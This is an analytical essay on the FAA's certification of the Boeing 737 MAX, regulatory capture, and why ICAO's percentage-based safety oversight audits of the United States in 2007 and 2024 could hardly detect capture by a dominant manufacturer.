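# FAA oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of ICAO safety audits

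## The crashes, the regulator and the meaning of capture

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. It licenses pilots, oversees airlines and repair stations, runs air traffic control and must approve a new aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In 2007 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards for states, audited US safety oversight and scored it at about 91 out of 100. The world average was 56, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008), and the FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, said that the audit "validates our systems approach to safety". The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. About two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

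There are several ways to reconcile the score with the crashes. The audit may have been out of date, since ICAO did not return until July 2024, according to its slides on that visit, *USOAP Audit of the United States*. The FAA may have been a good regulator that made one bad mistake. Or the auditors may have measured something other than what failed. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave a harsher explanation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), calling the FAA's weak supervision of Boeing "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". If they were right, it matters whether an audit of this kind could ever have detected the capture, and what evidence could.

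### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on 29 October 2018 and hit the Java Sea 13 minutes later, with 189 people on board. An Indonesian diver died during the recovery work. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft sent false readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This flight control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down without any input from the pilots.

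The fullest account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT. By its timeline, MCAS activated more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little and eventually pulled on the control column with over 100 pounds of force, against a regulatory limit of 75. The flight manuals did not mention MCAS. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and kept the plane flying by switching off the electric trim, but their log entry left out most of what had happened. The report lists nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) quotes a KNKT investigator as saying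 that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent.

According to ENA (2022), the Ethiopian news agency, Ethiopia's investigators also attributed the second crash to false sensor data and the software's reaction to it. American and French investigators objected. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the US investigators thought the Ethiopian report put heavy blame on Boeing and spared the pilots and the state-owned airline. The dispute is over how much the pilots contributed. A former US investigator quoted in the same article had "no doubt" that the software, MCAS, played a major role.

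### Who answers for the safety of a design

Four parties share responsibility for an airliner's design. The manufacturer must show, by analysis and test, that the design complies with the safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country reviews this evidence and, if satisfied, approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The MAX received an amended certificate because Boeing presented it as the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

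Other countries then decide whether to accept the certificate, a step regulators call validation. They may do technical work of their own, or hardly any, and a country that builds no airliners has little reason to employ engineers who could repeat the FAA's review. So the first MAX passengers, who flew with the Malaysian carrier Malindo Air in May 2017, were relying mostly on a judgement made in the United States.

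ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) examines "a State's capability in providing safety oversight", in ICAO's words. ICAO does not approve aircraft itself. The Express Tribune reported that the 2024 audit of the United States involved 12 auditors from 10 countries and covered 790 questions across eight areas in two weeks. The auditors examined laws, procedures, staffing and records for the whole national system, of which the certification of aircraft designs is one part.

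The FAA authorises outside people and organisations to make some findings of compliance on its behalf, mainly because it has too few staff to make them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) counts about 7,700 positions in the FAA's aviation safety branch. According to the ICAO slides, which use figures from June 2024, that branch oversees nearly 300,000 piloted aircraft, 4,945 repair stations and 1,420 approved manufacturers. The slides also list 8,371 designees, so more outsiders act for the FAA than it has safety staff. Much of this delegation is uncontroversial. About 2,300 of the designees work in aerospace medicine, and few people would want the FAA to employ enough doctors for some 450,000 medical examinations of aviation personnel.

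Design work is a harder case. Seventy-four organisations, including Boeing, hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company manages employees who act for the FAA. Checking a design takes expertise as well as staff. The engineers who best understand a new flight control system are usually the ones who designed it, and a regulator that redid every analysis would need something close to a second Boeing engineering department. Every aviation regulator delegates some work for these reasons, so delegation alone is not a sign of capture. But it does mean that the company seeking approval for a design pays some of the people who check it.

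### What capture is

It is easy to accuse a regulator of capture after a disaster. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers very often misdiagnose it. Observers see a regulator fail and its staff mix with the industry or leave to join it, and they infer capture. Such stories may well be plausible, but plausibility is "quite a distance from proof".

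Their definition of capture, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is demanding. It requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One bad certificate does not meet the first condition. The public interest is also hard to define, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from statutes. That helps in aviation, where few dispute that the regulator's first duty is safety, though people can still disagree about how much delay and expense a given margin of safety is worth. The last condition, intent, is probably the hardest for an outsider to establish.

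In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railroads. Olney expected that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is evidence only that a man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. Whether he was right depends on what the commission decided. A manufacturer's private boast about its hold over the FAA would likewise not prove capture without evidence from the agency's decisions.

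The most familiar way to influence a regulator is through material incentives. Officials or their agency can stand to gain or lose something, such as a later job, next year's budget or the goodwill of a senator with a factory in the state. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for the industry and later became a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. This kind of capture tends to leave records (employment histories, letters, lobbying disclosures), but the link between the job and the vote usually has to be inferred.

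Informational capture can happen without any reward to the regulator. The regulator depends on the company for the data and models it uses to judge the company's product, so it reaches the company's conclusions by reasoning honestly from the company's premises. An auditor may find every form complete and signed. The audit also needs to establish whether anyone at the regulator knew enough to reach a different conclusion, and a checklist is not well suited to that.

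Capture can also be cultural. Officials who work with one industry for years can come to see it as its own people do, and to think of the company as a partner and a sceptical colleague as an obstacle. Olney's "railroad view of things" is a fair description of this, and Carpenter and Moss include a chapter on it by James Kwak, "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis". Nobody writes this outlook into a procedure manual, so it is more likely to show when the regulator's own engineers disagree with the company and a manager has to back one side, or when someone asks the staff in confidence what their superiors care about.

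The informational and cultural forms fit the Carpenter and Moss definition less neatly than the material one, because either can develop without anyone at the company intending it. A strict reader might call them dependence and sympathy, and use the word "capture" only once the company exploits them. That distinction seems reasonable, but the regulator's decisions can be the same either way. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". They also set aside the older economic picture in which established firms always use regulators to keep rivals out. That picture differs from the complaint about the 737 MAX, which is that the FAA applied its rules too softly to a firm already in the market.

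### Failures that are not capture

A regulator can fail badly without being captured, for example because it has too few staff. Understaffing should lead it to miss problems and work slowly across all the firms it oversees, large and small, and more funding should largely fix the problem.

A regulator that approves an unsafe design may be mistaken rather than captured. The KNKT's account of the certification of MCAS is close to this. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and the design's reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements". The House committee's staff took this compliance as proof that the system was broken, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. They have a point, but bad rules are evidence of capture only if the industry distorted them.

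The FAA may also have been deceived. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a press release, lists information that Boeing withheld from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. This concealment is, if anything, slight evidence against complete capture, because a company has little need to hide bad news from a regulator that will approve the design regardless. But a regulator that depends on the company for its information is easy to deceive, so capture and deception can both be part of the explanation.

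The evidence seldom points to a single explanation. The KNKT found that Boeing did not submit required documentation on MCAS and that the FAA "did not sufficiently oversee" Boeing's ODA. Boeing's omission may have been deception or carelessness. The FAA's weak oversight fits a regulator short of engineers about as well as it fits one that had come to trust the company too much. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure made a more telling claim, that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Where that happened, the experts were in post, knew enough to object and did object, so a shortage of staff or knowledge is a poor explanation. Hiring more experts would not have helped much if managers were free to overrule them too.

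### Why Boeing is a special case

All this is harder when the regulated industry consists largely of one company and the country wants that company to succeed. Boeing is the only American builder of large airliners, and its *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) calls it the "top U.S. exporter". The report gives revenue of $89.5 billion for 2025, including $27.2 billion from defence and space, and a workforce of about 182,000, more than twenty times the size of the FAA's aviation safety branch. Boeing (2026) reported 600 airliner deliveries in 2025 and orders for over 6,100 more, roughly ten years' work at that pace. The jobs are concentrated in a few states. Boeing's *Our Company* shows that 67,567 of its 172,449 workers were in Washington state at the end of 2024, 17,387 in Missouri and 13,948 in California.

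Boeing is a national champion, a company whose commercial success its home government treats as a national interest. The US government buys Boeing's military aircraft and helps to finance its exports. AviationPros notes that the US Export-Import Bank finalised $281 million in loan guarantees for Ethiopian Airlines to buy more MAX aircraft one day before Ethiopia published its final report on flight 302. It is proper for an export bank to support exports. But the FAA belongs to the same government, and if it refused approval or delayed it for long, it would hurt exporters, the armed forces' main suppliers and voters in several states.

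Capture might look different when a regulator oversees one dominant firm. The regulator has no domestic competitor to compare the firm with, and many of the relevant experts work there or used to. Politicians also have more reason to fight for the firm than they would for one of many. A minister or legislator worried about jobs can put pressure on the regulator without the company asking, so regulation may come to favour the industry without the "intent and action of the industry itself" that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The people at risk may also live in other countries. Only eight of the 346 people killed in the crashes were US citizens, and the other victims' governments had no vote on the FAA's budget and no say in whom it promoted.

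A lenient regulator arguably doesn't help a manufacturer in the long run, when Boeing and its passengers surely want the same thing. The crashes and the grounding that followed cut Boeing's quarterly profit by more than half in 2019, as Molloy reported, and its deliveries in 2025 were the highest since 2018 but still below that year's level. The House investigators argued that the MAX programme was shaped by more immediate pressures, because Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's A320neo and was under heavy financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

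## How the ICAO audit scored the United States

ICAO's auditors do not set out to detect pressure of that kind. ICAO began its audit programme in 1999 to check states' oversight systems. By the start of 2025, it had carried out some form of audit in 187 of its 193 member states. According to ICAO, those 187 states account for 99% of international air traffic.

### From eight elements to one percentage

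The audit method starts from eight "critical elements" that ICAO expects in any oversight system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, defines them. Five are "establishment" elements, which the state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with the money and staff to apply them, qualified technical personnel, and guidance for those personnel. The other three are "implementation" elements, which require the state to license and certify people and companies, keep them under surveillance afterwards, and resolve the safety problems it finds. A captured regulator could easily have good laws and detailed manuals, so any sign of capture in an audit is most likely to appear in surveillance and the resolution of problems.

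ICAO also divides the system by subject into eight audit areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. Airworthiness includes the approval of new designs, along with more routine matters such as the aircraft register and the approval of repair stations. Every protocol question belongs to one element and one area. The 790 questions in the 2024 audit came from an edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024.

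Before the auditors arrive, the state describes its aviation activity in a questionnaire, answers the protocol questions itself and lists where its rules differ from ICAO's standards. ICAO uses this material to decide how long the audit should last and how many auditors to send. It does not validate the material at this stage, so its planning depends partly on the state's own account.

On site, the auditors go through the questions with officials, ask for documents and records, and visit some companies. They mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Questions about aircraft design, for example, do not apply to a country that designs no aircraft. The state has to show that it complies, so if the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, they issue a finding and mark the question not satisfactory. ICAO ties each finding to a single question, however many deficiencies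 the finding describes, so a small gap in a procedure lowers the state's score as much as a complete failure to follow it.

The state then writes a corrective action plan, and ICAO later checks the result. ICAO either sends a team or, if the question concerns only laws and written procedures, reviews documents at its headquarters. The mark changes once the state has resolved every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified the evidence.

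The headline score, effective implementation or EI, is simple arithmetic:

EI (%) = (satisfactory protocol questions ÷ applicable protocol questions) × 100

ICAO calculates the score for the whole state, for each area and for each element. It also calculates one score for the three implementation elements alone and another for "priority" questions, those with a significant impact on operational safety. All questions have equal weight in the overall score, which is the one governments announce. Whether a state's certificate of registration copies the wording and layout of ICAO's model therefore counts as much as whether the state supervises the outsiders who do its airworthiness work.

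### The American scores

ICAO audited the United States in 2007, during a cycle that began in April 2005 and was meant to finish in 2010. AIN's *ICAO gives U.S. high marks for safety* (2008) described the resulting score of 91 as a measure of compliance with more than 9,500 international standards, and noted that the auditors had also studied the accident investigation board, the Coast Guard and the agency that regulates hazardous cargo. The comparison with the world average of 56 needs some care, because ICAO had completed only 61 audits in the cycle by the end of July 2007, and the average that newspapers printed a year later probably left out many countries.

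The exact figure was 91.13%, according to slides on ICAO's website in which American officials share what they learned from the later audit. It fell to 90.9% in 2020 without another visit from auditors, very likely because ICAO issued a new edition of its protocol questions that year. ICAO recalculates every state's score when it amends the questions.

By 2020, both crashes had happened, regulators around the world had grounded the MAX, and the Indonesian investigators had criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing, yet the American score fell by less than a quarter of a point. This reflected ICAO's method more than leniency. A score changes when ICAO checks something or changes the questions, so an accident does not change it directly. ICAO can reopen a state's marks between audits by sending a mandatory information request, and a state that fails to answer adequately can receive a finding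 or worse. ICAO lists checks arising from such requests in Russia in 2022, Egypt in 2023 and Rwanda in 2024. If it sent the United States a request after the crashes, the request had no visible effect on the score.

The United States went 17 years between audits, even though the programme has been called "continuous monitoring" since January 2013. ICAO schedules its visits by risk, based on a state's previous results, the amount of flying it oversees and its progress in fixing known problems. The volume of American air traffic should have made an earlier visit more likely, but the previous score of 91 would have made it less likely. An awkward result of this arrangement is that the states with the highest scores can go longest without anyone checking whether they still deserve them.

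The auditors returned from 10 to 24 July 2024. In August, The Air Current reported, citing an internal FAA meeting, that the auditors had identified no significant safety concerns. It called this a win for an agency under scrutiny for its oversight of Boeing. The FAA's *Safety* page gives the overall score, which came out by January 2025, as 89.08%, with no significant safety concerns. The world average at the end of 2024 was 68.67%.

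If nearly all of the 790 questions applied to the United States, the auditors marked about 85 of them not satisfactory. (No whole number of passes out of 790 gives 89.08%, so at least a few questions cannot have applied.) The FAA's announcement does not list those questions or break down the score by area. ICAO has a public viewer that charts each state's score in each area, but it shares findings on individual questions only with member governments, through a restricted website. Officials in Canada or Brazil could therefore look up whether the FAA passed the questions on delegation, but the American public could not.

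### Reading the dates

ICAO audited the United States in 2007, about ten years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The 91% score therefore does not cover that certification, and a regulator can change a good deal in that time. The dates also undercut people who still cite the score alongside the two crashes, usually to suggest that the auditors examined the FAA's arrangements with Boeing and found nothing wrong.

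The 2024 audit is a fairer test because Congress, prosecutors and several expert panels had by then reported on the FAA's supervision of Boeing, and auditors could have used those reports to decide where to look. The score was 1.8 points lower than the recalculated figure from 2007, so judging by the percentage alone, little had changed at the FAA in 17 years. By comparison, among the repeat audits that ICAO analysed, the states that improved gained about 21 points on average, and those that declined lost about 15.

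The 2024 audit is still not a clean test, because the FAA had changed its certification procedures after the crashes. The FAA might have earned a high score through those changes, or it might have received the same score if ICAO had audited it in 2017. The overall score is not enough to tell which.

AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* reports that Canada's score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in its latest audit, in June 2023. The confidential audit report, which a news agency obtained, raised concerns about aircraft operations, airports and air navigation, and recommended better monitoring of compliance with the rules. Since ICAO's auditors are willing to give a low score to a wealthy state with a long-established regulator, the American result carries some information. It suggests at least that the FAA's laws, staffing and procedures were in better order than Canada's across the full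 range of audit questions.

Governments seem more careful to explain what the audit measures when they have done badly. Canadian airlines and their regulator defended the country's safety record and said, accurately, that ICAO had assessed regulatory oversight, not the safety of the aircraft. According to Occupational Health & Safety, Sturgell said in 2008 that the American score showed "our priorities are in the right place".

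### What the auditors ask about delegation

A table on ICAO's website lists its airworthiness questions alongside those the FAA uses to assess foreign regulators. Six of ICAO's questions relate directly to the complaint about the FAA and Boeing. They refer to the "airworthiness inspection division", the part of a regulator that inspects aircraft and the firms that maintain them.

| Question | Critical element | What ICAO asks |
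|---|---|---|
| 5.029 | State system and functions | If the state itself operates or maintains aircraft, is there "a clear separation of authority" between that agency and the regulator? |
| 5.033 | State system and functions | Does the division have "sufficient human resources to carry out its functions and mandate"? |
| 5.037 | Qualified technical personnel | If the division delegates duties, has the state set competency requirements for those who take them on? |
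| 5.039 | State system and functions | Are the delegated tasks "clearly defined"? |
| 5.041 | Surveillance obligations | Does the division "conduct surveillance" of the tasks it has delegated? |
| 5.043 | Resolution of safety issues | If it finds deficiencies in delegated work, does it have a process for resolving them? |

These are sensible questions, and many regulators would struggle with them. Question 5.041 comes closest to what the House investigators alleged. For this question, the auditor looks for a surveillance programme and records showing that the regulator follows it. A regulator that visits the company on schedule and writes up each visit can produce those records, whether it presses the company hard or seldom presses a point. To tell the difference, the auditor would need to know what the inspectors should have noticed, which takes technical knowledge of the company's product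 and much more time.

Question 5.043 has the same problem. An agency whose managers overrule their specialists, as the House investigators said the FAA's did, may well have a written process for resolving technical disputes, and may have followed it. The auditor can confirm that each file reached a resolution. A determined auditor might notice that the resolutions tended to favor the company, but the wording of the question does not require comparing outcomes across files.

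Question 5.037 deals with competence, a requirement a large manufacturer has little trouble meeting, since its engineers may know more about their aircraft than anyone at the regulator. But their employer has an interest in what they conclude, and a competency requirement does not address that conflict of interest.

Question 5.029 covers independence, but only for states that run their own aircraft or maintenance businesses. Many governments own an airline, and a regulator that answers to the same minister as the airline has an obvious conflict of interest. Boeing is a private company, and the question does not cover a government that owns no shares in a manufacturer but badly wants it to succeed.

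ICAO requires states to give their oversight staff guidance on ethics and on "actual or perceived conflicts of interest". It sets a stricter standard for accident investigators, who should be free from instructions and from the influence of courts and aviation authorities, and it reports that more than half of states fall short of this. It also warns that supervising air traffic controllers becomes harder when the regulator and the air traffic service are under the same management, as they are in the United States. ICAO's auditors therefore do examine whether one public body is too close to another, but the audit questions deal much less with closeness between a regulator and a private firm.

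The six questions, however, concern the inspection of aircraft in service, while a new design is mostly handled by a regulator's engineering staff. The table refers to a separate part of ICAO's airworthiness questions on design certification and production, and ICAO's statistics have headings for type certification and design organisations. An audit of the United States therefore does cover the function that approved the MAX, and the design questions may well cover delegation in more depth than the six above. The table also mentions a deadline in November 2022, so the auditors of 2007 worked from an earlier edition.

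### How much a failure would cost

If all 790 questions apply to a state and it fails all four on delegation (5.037, 5.039, 5.041 and 5.043), its score falls by 4 ÷ 790, or about half a percentage point, for example from 91.1% to 90.6%. If it also fails the questions on staffing and on separation from state-run operators, it loses another quarter of a point. Even if the design part of the questionnaire had ten more questions about delegation and the state failed them all, the total loss would be about two points, and newspapers would still report a score of 89%, well above the rest of the world.

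Four failures would affect the score for a single area more than the overall score. An area of average size has about 99 questions, so four failures there would lower its score by about four points. An analyst could notice that drop, but could not tell from the score whether the failures concerned favouritism towards a manufacturer or training records and technical libraries. The auditors would have had to fail the United States on about 160 more questions to lower its score from 89% to the world average. Favouritism towards one manufacturer could not plausibly cause that many failures, because most of the questions have nothing to do with manufacturers.

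Only one of the six questions, the one on staffing, has priority status in ICAO's table. A state could therefore fail all four questions on delegation with no effect on its score for priority questions.

Averages of this kind suit ICAO's main purpose reasonably well, which is to find states whose whole system is weak, such as those with no trained inspectors or an aviation law decades out of date, and direct help to them. These states fail questions in every area, so their scores are low. Capture by a dominant firm is a narrow fault in a system that otherwise works, and a percentage taken over the whole system is a very poor way to detect it.

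ICAO can flag a single serious fault as a "significant safety concern". This applies when a state lets the holder of a certificate or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. One such concern can damage a state's reputation whatever its percentage score. But the definition requires a breach of the minimum requirements, and according to the Indonesian investigators, MCAS met them. On that reading, an auditor who reviewed the MAX file in 2018 would have had no grounds to raise a concern about the design. The auditor would have needed to argue that the requirements, or the assumptions behind them, were wrong.

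### Eighteen months of preparation

American officials started preparing for the 2024 audit in January 2023, a year and a half beforehand. Their slides on ICAO's website, which offer advice to other states, describe the preparations. The officials held monthly meetings across the agencies involved, ran webinars, made training videos for the staff whom the auditors would interview, and consulted government lawyers about the approval of evidence. They reviewed the corrective action plans from 2007. They held mock audits with FAA employees who are qualified ICAO auditors, and ICAO's regional office helped with practice assessments. The officials also "identified possible vulnerabilities in the overall system and acted to mitigate findings".

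That last phrase could mean two things. If the officials found a procedure that nobody followed and made people follow it, preparing for the audit fixed a real problem. ICAO wants states to prepare for this reason, and its regional office did nothing improper by helping. If they found a weak spot and worked out how to present it, the auditors saw a better system than the one that existed. Probably both happened, but the slides do not list the vulnerabilities, so we cannot tell how much effort went into each.

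The auditors had much less time. They spent 11 days in the country, nine of them on the audit. The team of 12 also had to cover the defence department and the communications regulator, according to The Express Tribune. If they divided the 790 questions evenly, each auditor had to settle more than seven a day, or about one an hour. An hour may be plenty of time to confirm that a procedure exists and look at a few examples, but it is not long to judge whether the FAA was supervising Boeing well, when the FAA had to account for 74 organisations with delegated powers.

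The slides also contain some evidence that the audit was more than a formality. The U.S. officials complained that the auditors asked for large amounts of evidence at short notice, did not coordinate with one another about what they were looking for, and provided no way to resolve disagreements during the audit. Staff had to work over the weekend. But much of the advice in the slides concerns presentation, such as appointing a "champion" to help with each audit area, preparing screenshots with the relevant paragraphs highlighted, and always keeping in mind which critical element a question belongs to. An auditor who relies on the state to select the evidence is in a similar position to a regulator who relies on a manufacturer for test data.

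### ICAO's answer

ICAO says its audit scores measure only a state's capability for oversight, not the likelihood of crashes. It "does not directly audit the aviation industry or aviation service providers", and it tells travellers who want to know whether a particular airline or aircraft is safe to consult their national authorities. ICAO also says that even a significant safety concern does not necessarily point to a particular safety deficiency.

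This is a good answer to the complaint that a country that scored 91% should not have produced an unsafe aircraft. It is a weaker answer to the House investigators' complaint about the FAA's supervision of Boeing, because ICAO claims to assess supervision. Its definition of the surveillance element includes "the surveillance of personnel designated by the Authority" to do oversight work on the Authority's behalf. If the investigators were right, the FAA failed at something the score measures.

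ICAO's auditors often find that states supervise delegated work badly. ICAO reports that somewhat fewer than half of member states have no effective documented process for checking delegated airworthiness tasks. Most have no effective system for supervising the outside examiners who test pilots and mechanics, and about 45% do not properly supervise the doctors who certify pilots as fit to fly. ICAO also insists that a state remains responsible for the tasks it delegates and still needs enough staff of its own to deal with the delegates and understand their reports.

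The audit can therefore detect a regulator that has delegated its work and stopped supervising it. In these passages, ICAO mostly describes regulators that did not write a programme, hire or train inspectors, or carry out visits. The FAA had procedures, a large staff and a long history of supervising delegates, and the case against it was that it used them badly.

ICAO's figures suggest that states everywhere find it harder to act on safety procedures than to write them. Between 2014 and 2024, the world average rose by 9.6 points on the five establishment elements but by less than four on the three implementation elements. The lowest score of all, 57%, was for resolving safety problems. For a regulator suspected of capture, the score on the implementation elements alone would be more useful than the overall score, especially if it came with the findings on surveillance and resolution. ICAO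 calculates the implementation score for every state it audits, but the FAA's public announcement of the 2024 result gives only the overall score of 89.08%.

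## How certification work on the 737 MAX passed to Boeing

ICAO's auditors could check that the FAA had procedures for supervising the people it delegates to. The evidence of how the FAA used those procedures on the 737 MAX is in the certification papers. On 19 March 2019, nine days after the Ethiopian crash, the US transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, asked her department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) for "an objective and detailed factual history" of the aircraft's approval. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published a timeline at the end of June 2020, without recommendations. Together, the timeline and the records that House investigators gathered show how work that the FAA had planned to do itself passed to Boeing.

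### From the FAA's designees to Boeing's unit

Federal law (49 U.S.C. 44702(d)) allows the head of the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to "a qualified private person". The agency has used such powers for more than fifty years. For design work it relied heavily on designated engineering representatives, individual engineers who were often on a manufacturer's payroll but whom the FAA appointed and who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both this system and the one that replaced it. He told The Seattle Times that under the old system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide matters as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there".

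The FAA created the new system, the ODA, with *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) and finished introducing it four years later. The rule is now subpart D of part 183 in title 14 of the federal regulations, and eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) has the full text. A company applies by describing the functions it wants to perform and showing that it has the staff and experience for them. It also writes a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve. The company then runs a "unit" of its own employees, with at least one administrator, and appoints the members by the procedure in the manual.

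The FAA kept considerable power under this rule. The unit may do only what the manual lists, and no member may issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. The agency can inspect the company's records and premises "at any time and for any reason", and it can also suspend or end the authorisation for any reason.

The FAA gave up choosing the unit members and much of its direct contact with them. Because Boeing had long experience as a delegated organisation, it could appoint members with very little FAA involvement. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the members and the FAA's specialists. According to the House committee's staff, this was partly deliberate, because the FAA wanted fewer queries from Boeing's designees to reach its technical experts.

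Two provisions are especially relevant to capture. The company must ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect the work of its unit members, so the party with the most to gain from interfering is also responsible for preventing it. The FAA can check, but it would usually need to hear of a problem first. The company must also notify the FAA of conditions that might make a product unsafe, but this duty applies to products that the unit has already approved. The House investigators found no specific requirement for unit members to tell the FAA if they had doubts about a design during development.

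### The office that supervised Boeing

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle supervised Boeing's unit and did the certification work that the FAA had kept for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the office's staff at 45, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The inspector general counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers. Both sources gave Boeing's unit about 1,500 members, more than 60 for every engineer in the FAA office.

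That ratio is less worrying than it sounds, because supervisors do not have to repeat the work of the people they supervise. The House committee also cites a more worrying finding from the panel, that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience. Two people could perhaps have followed the difficult points of an aircraft if somebody had pointed them out, but it is hard to see how they could have found them on their own.

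The FAA knew the office was under strain. A draft slide in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Management Team (ACMT) Gallery Walk Station Materials* (2023) compares the office's capacity with Boeing's forecast of the number of papers it would send for a response, such as flight test plans and documents on items the FAA had retained. Boeing expected the number to grow by 15% a year, reaching 840 a quarter by the end of 2017. According to the slide, this would put more pressure on "already constrained FAA resources". Every item the FAA retained added to that workload, so the office had a practical reason to delegate, regardless of Boeing's views.

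### From application to certificate

Boeing applied to amend the 737's type certificate on 27 January 2012. In June it gave the FAA a paper listing 201 significant changes from the previous model, the 737-800. Of these, 94 were to the aircraft's systems and 13 of those to its flight controls. The FAA replied in July that the MAX was "a significant product level change". (After the crashes, the agency's website described the same changes as "minor".)

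The FAA's answer mattered because of the changed product rule. Under this rule, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved aircraft must meet the regulations in force on the day it applies for approval, but only for the parts it changes and the areas they affect. Even for these, it can ask for an exception if meeting the newer regulation would add little to safety or would be impractical. An amended certificate therefore combines old and new requirements, and the regulator and the company have to negotiate which ones apply.

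The most important exception on the MAX concerned crew alerts. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a central display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such display, and Boeing acknowledged in an internal presentation in June 2012 that the MAX's alerts would not meet the latest regulation. The presenter proposed to argue that compliance was impractical, asked the finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story", and noted that the plan needed the support of Boeing's unit members, who were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think the display might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two planes that crashed.

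This looks bad for the FAA, but its regulations allow it to weigh the expense against the benefit and side with Boeing. The request for the unit members' support is more troubling, because it was an attempt to win over, for the company, people who were meant to judge the proposal for the FAA.

Once the parties know which regulations apply, the manufacturer writes certification plans. Each plan sets out the analyses, tests and inspections by which the company will show that some part of the aircraft complies. The FAA then decides which plans to retain and which to delegate to the company's unit. Under the ODA, it was supposed to hand over well-understood, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. Whoever holds the plan reviews the evidence and makes the finding of compliance. The House committee and The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down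 MCAS*, a newspaper account of the timeline, give these figures for the MAX:

| Date | Certification plans | Delegated to Boeing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 87 | 28 | 32% |
| November 2016 | 91 | 79 | 87% |
| March 2017 | 91 | 91 | 100% |

The international panel put the initial share at about 40%, so it may have counted slightly differently. It also said the FAA did not seem to commonly let other companies accept their own certification plans, though it had not looked closely at those companies.

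The last row shows that by the time the FAA issued the certificate, it had given Boeing the final approval of every plan. The FAA still took part in the certification. Its engineers had spent years on the plans it retained, and its own pilots flew the aircraft before approval. It is normal for the FAA to hand over some plans during a project, since a plan may need the agency's attention while the method of compliance is in dispute and very little once everyone agrees on it. The figures do not show which plans were of that kind and which the FAA ought to have kept. To tell them apart, one has to follow a single system through the process.

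### MCAS on its way through the process

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and because the aircraft sits low, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, or loss of lift. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down.

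The list of 201 changes mentioned MCAS briefly, as a modification to the flight control computer's software. A year later, in June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe it to outsiders. The minutes record a worry that if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact", and a unit member approved describing it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing's lawyers later replied that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. That is true, but the inspector general still treated the meeting as an example of how Boeing presented the system "in order to meet program goals".

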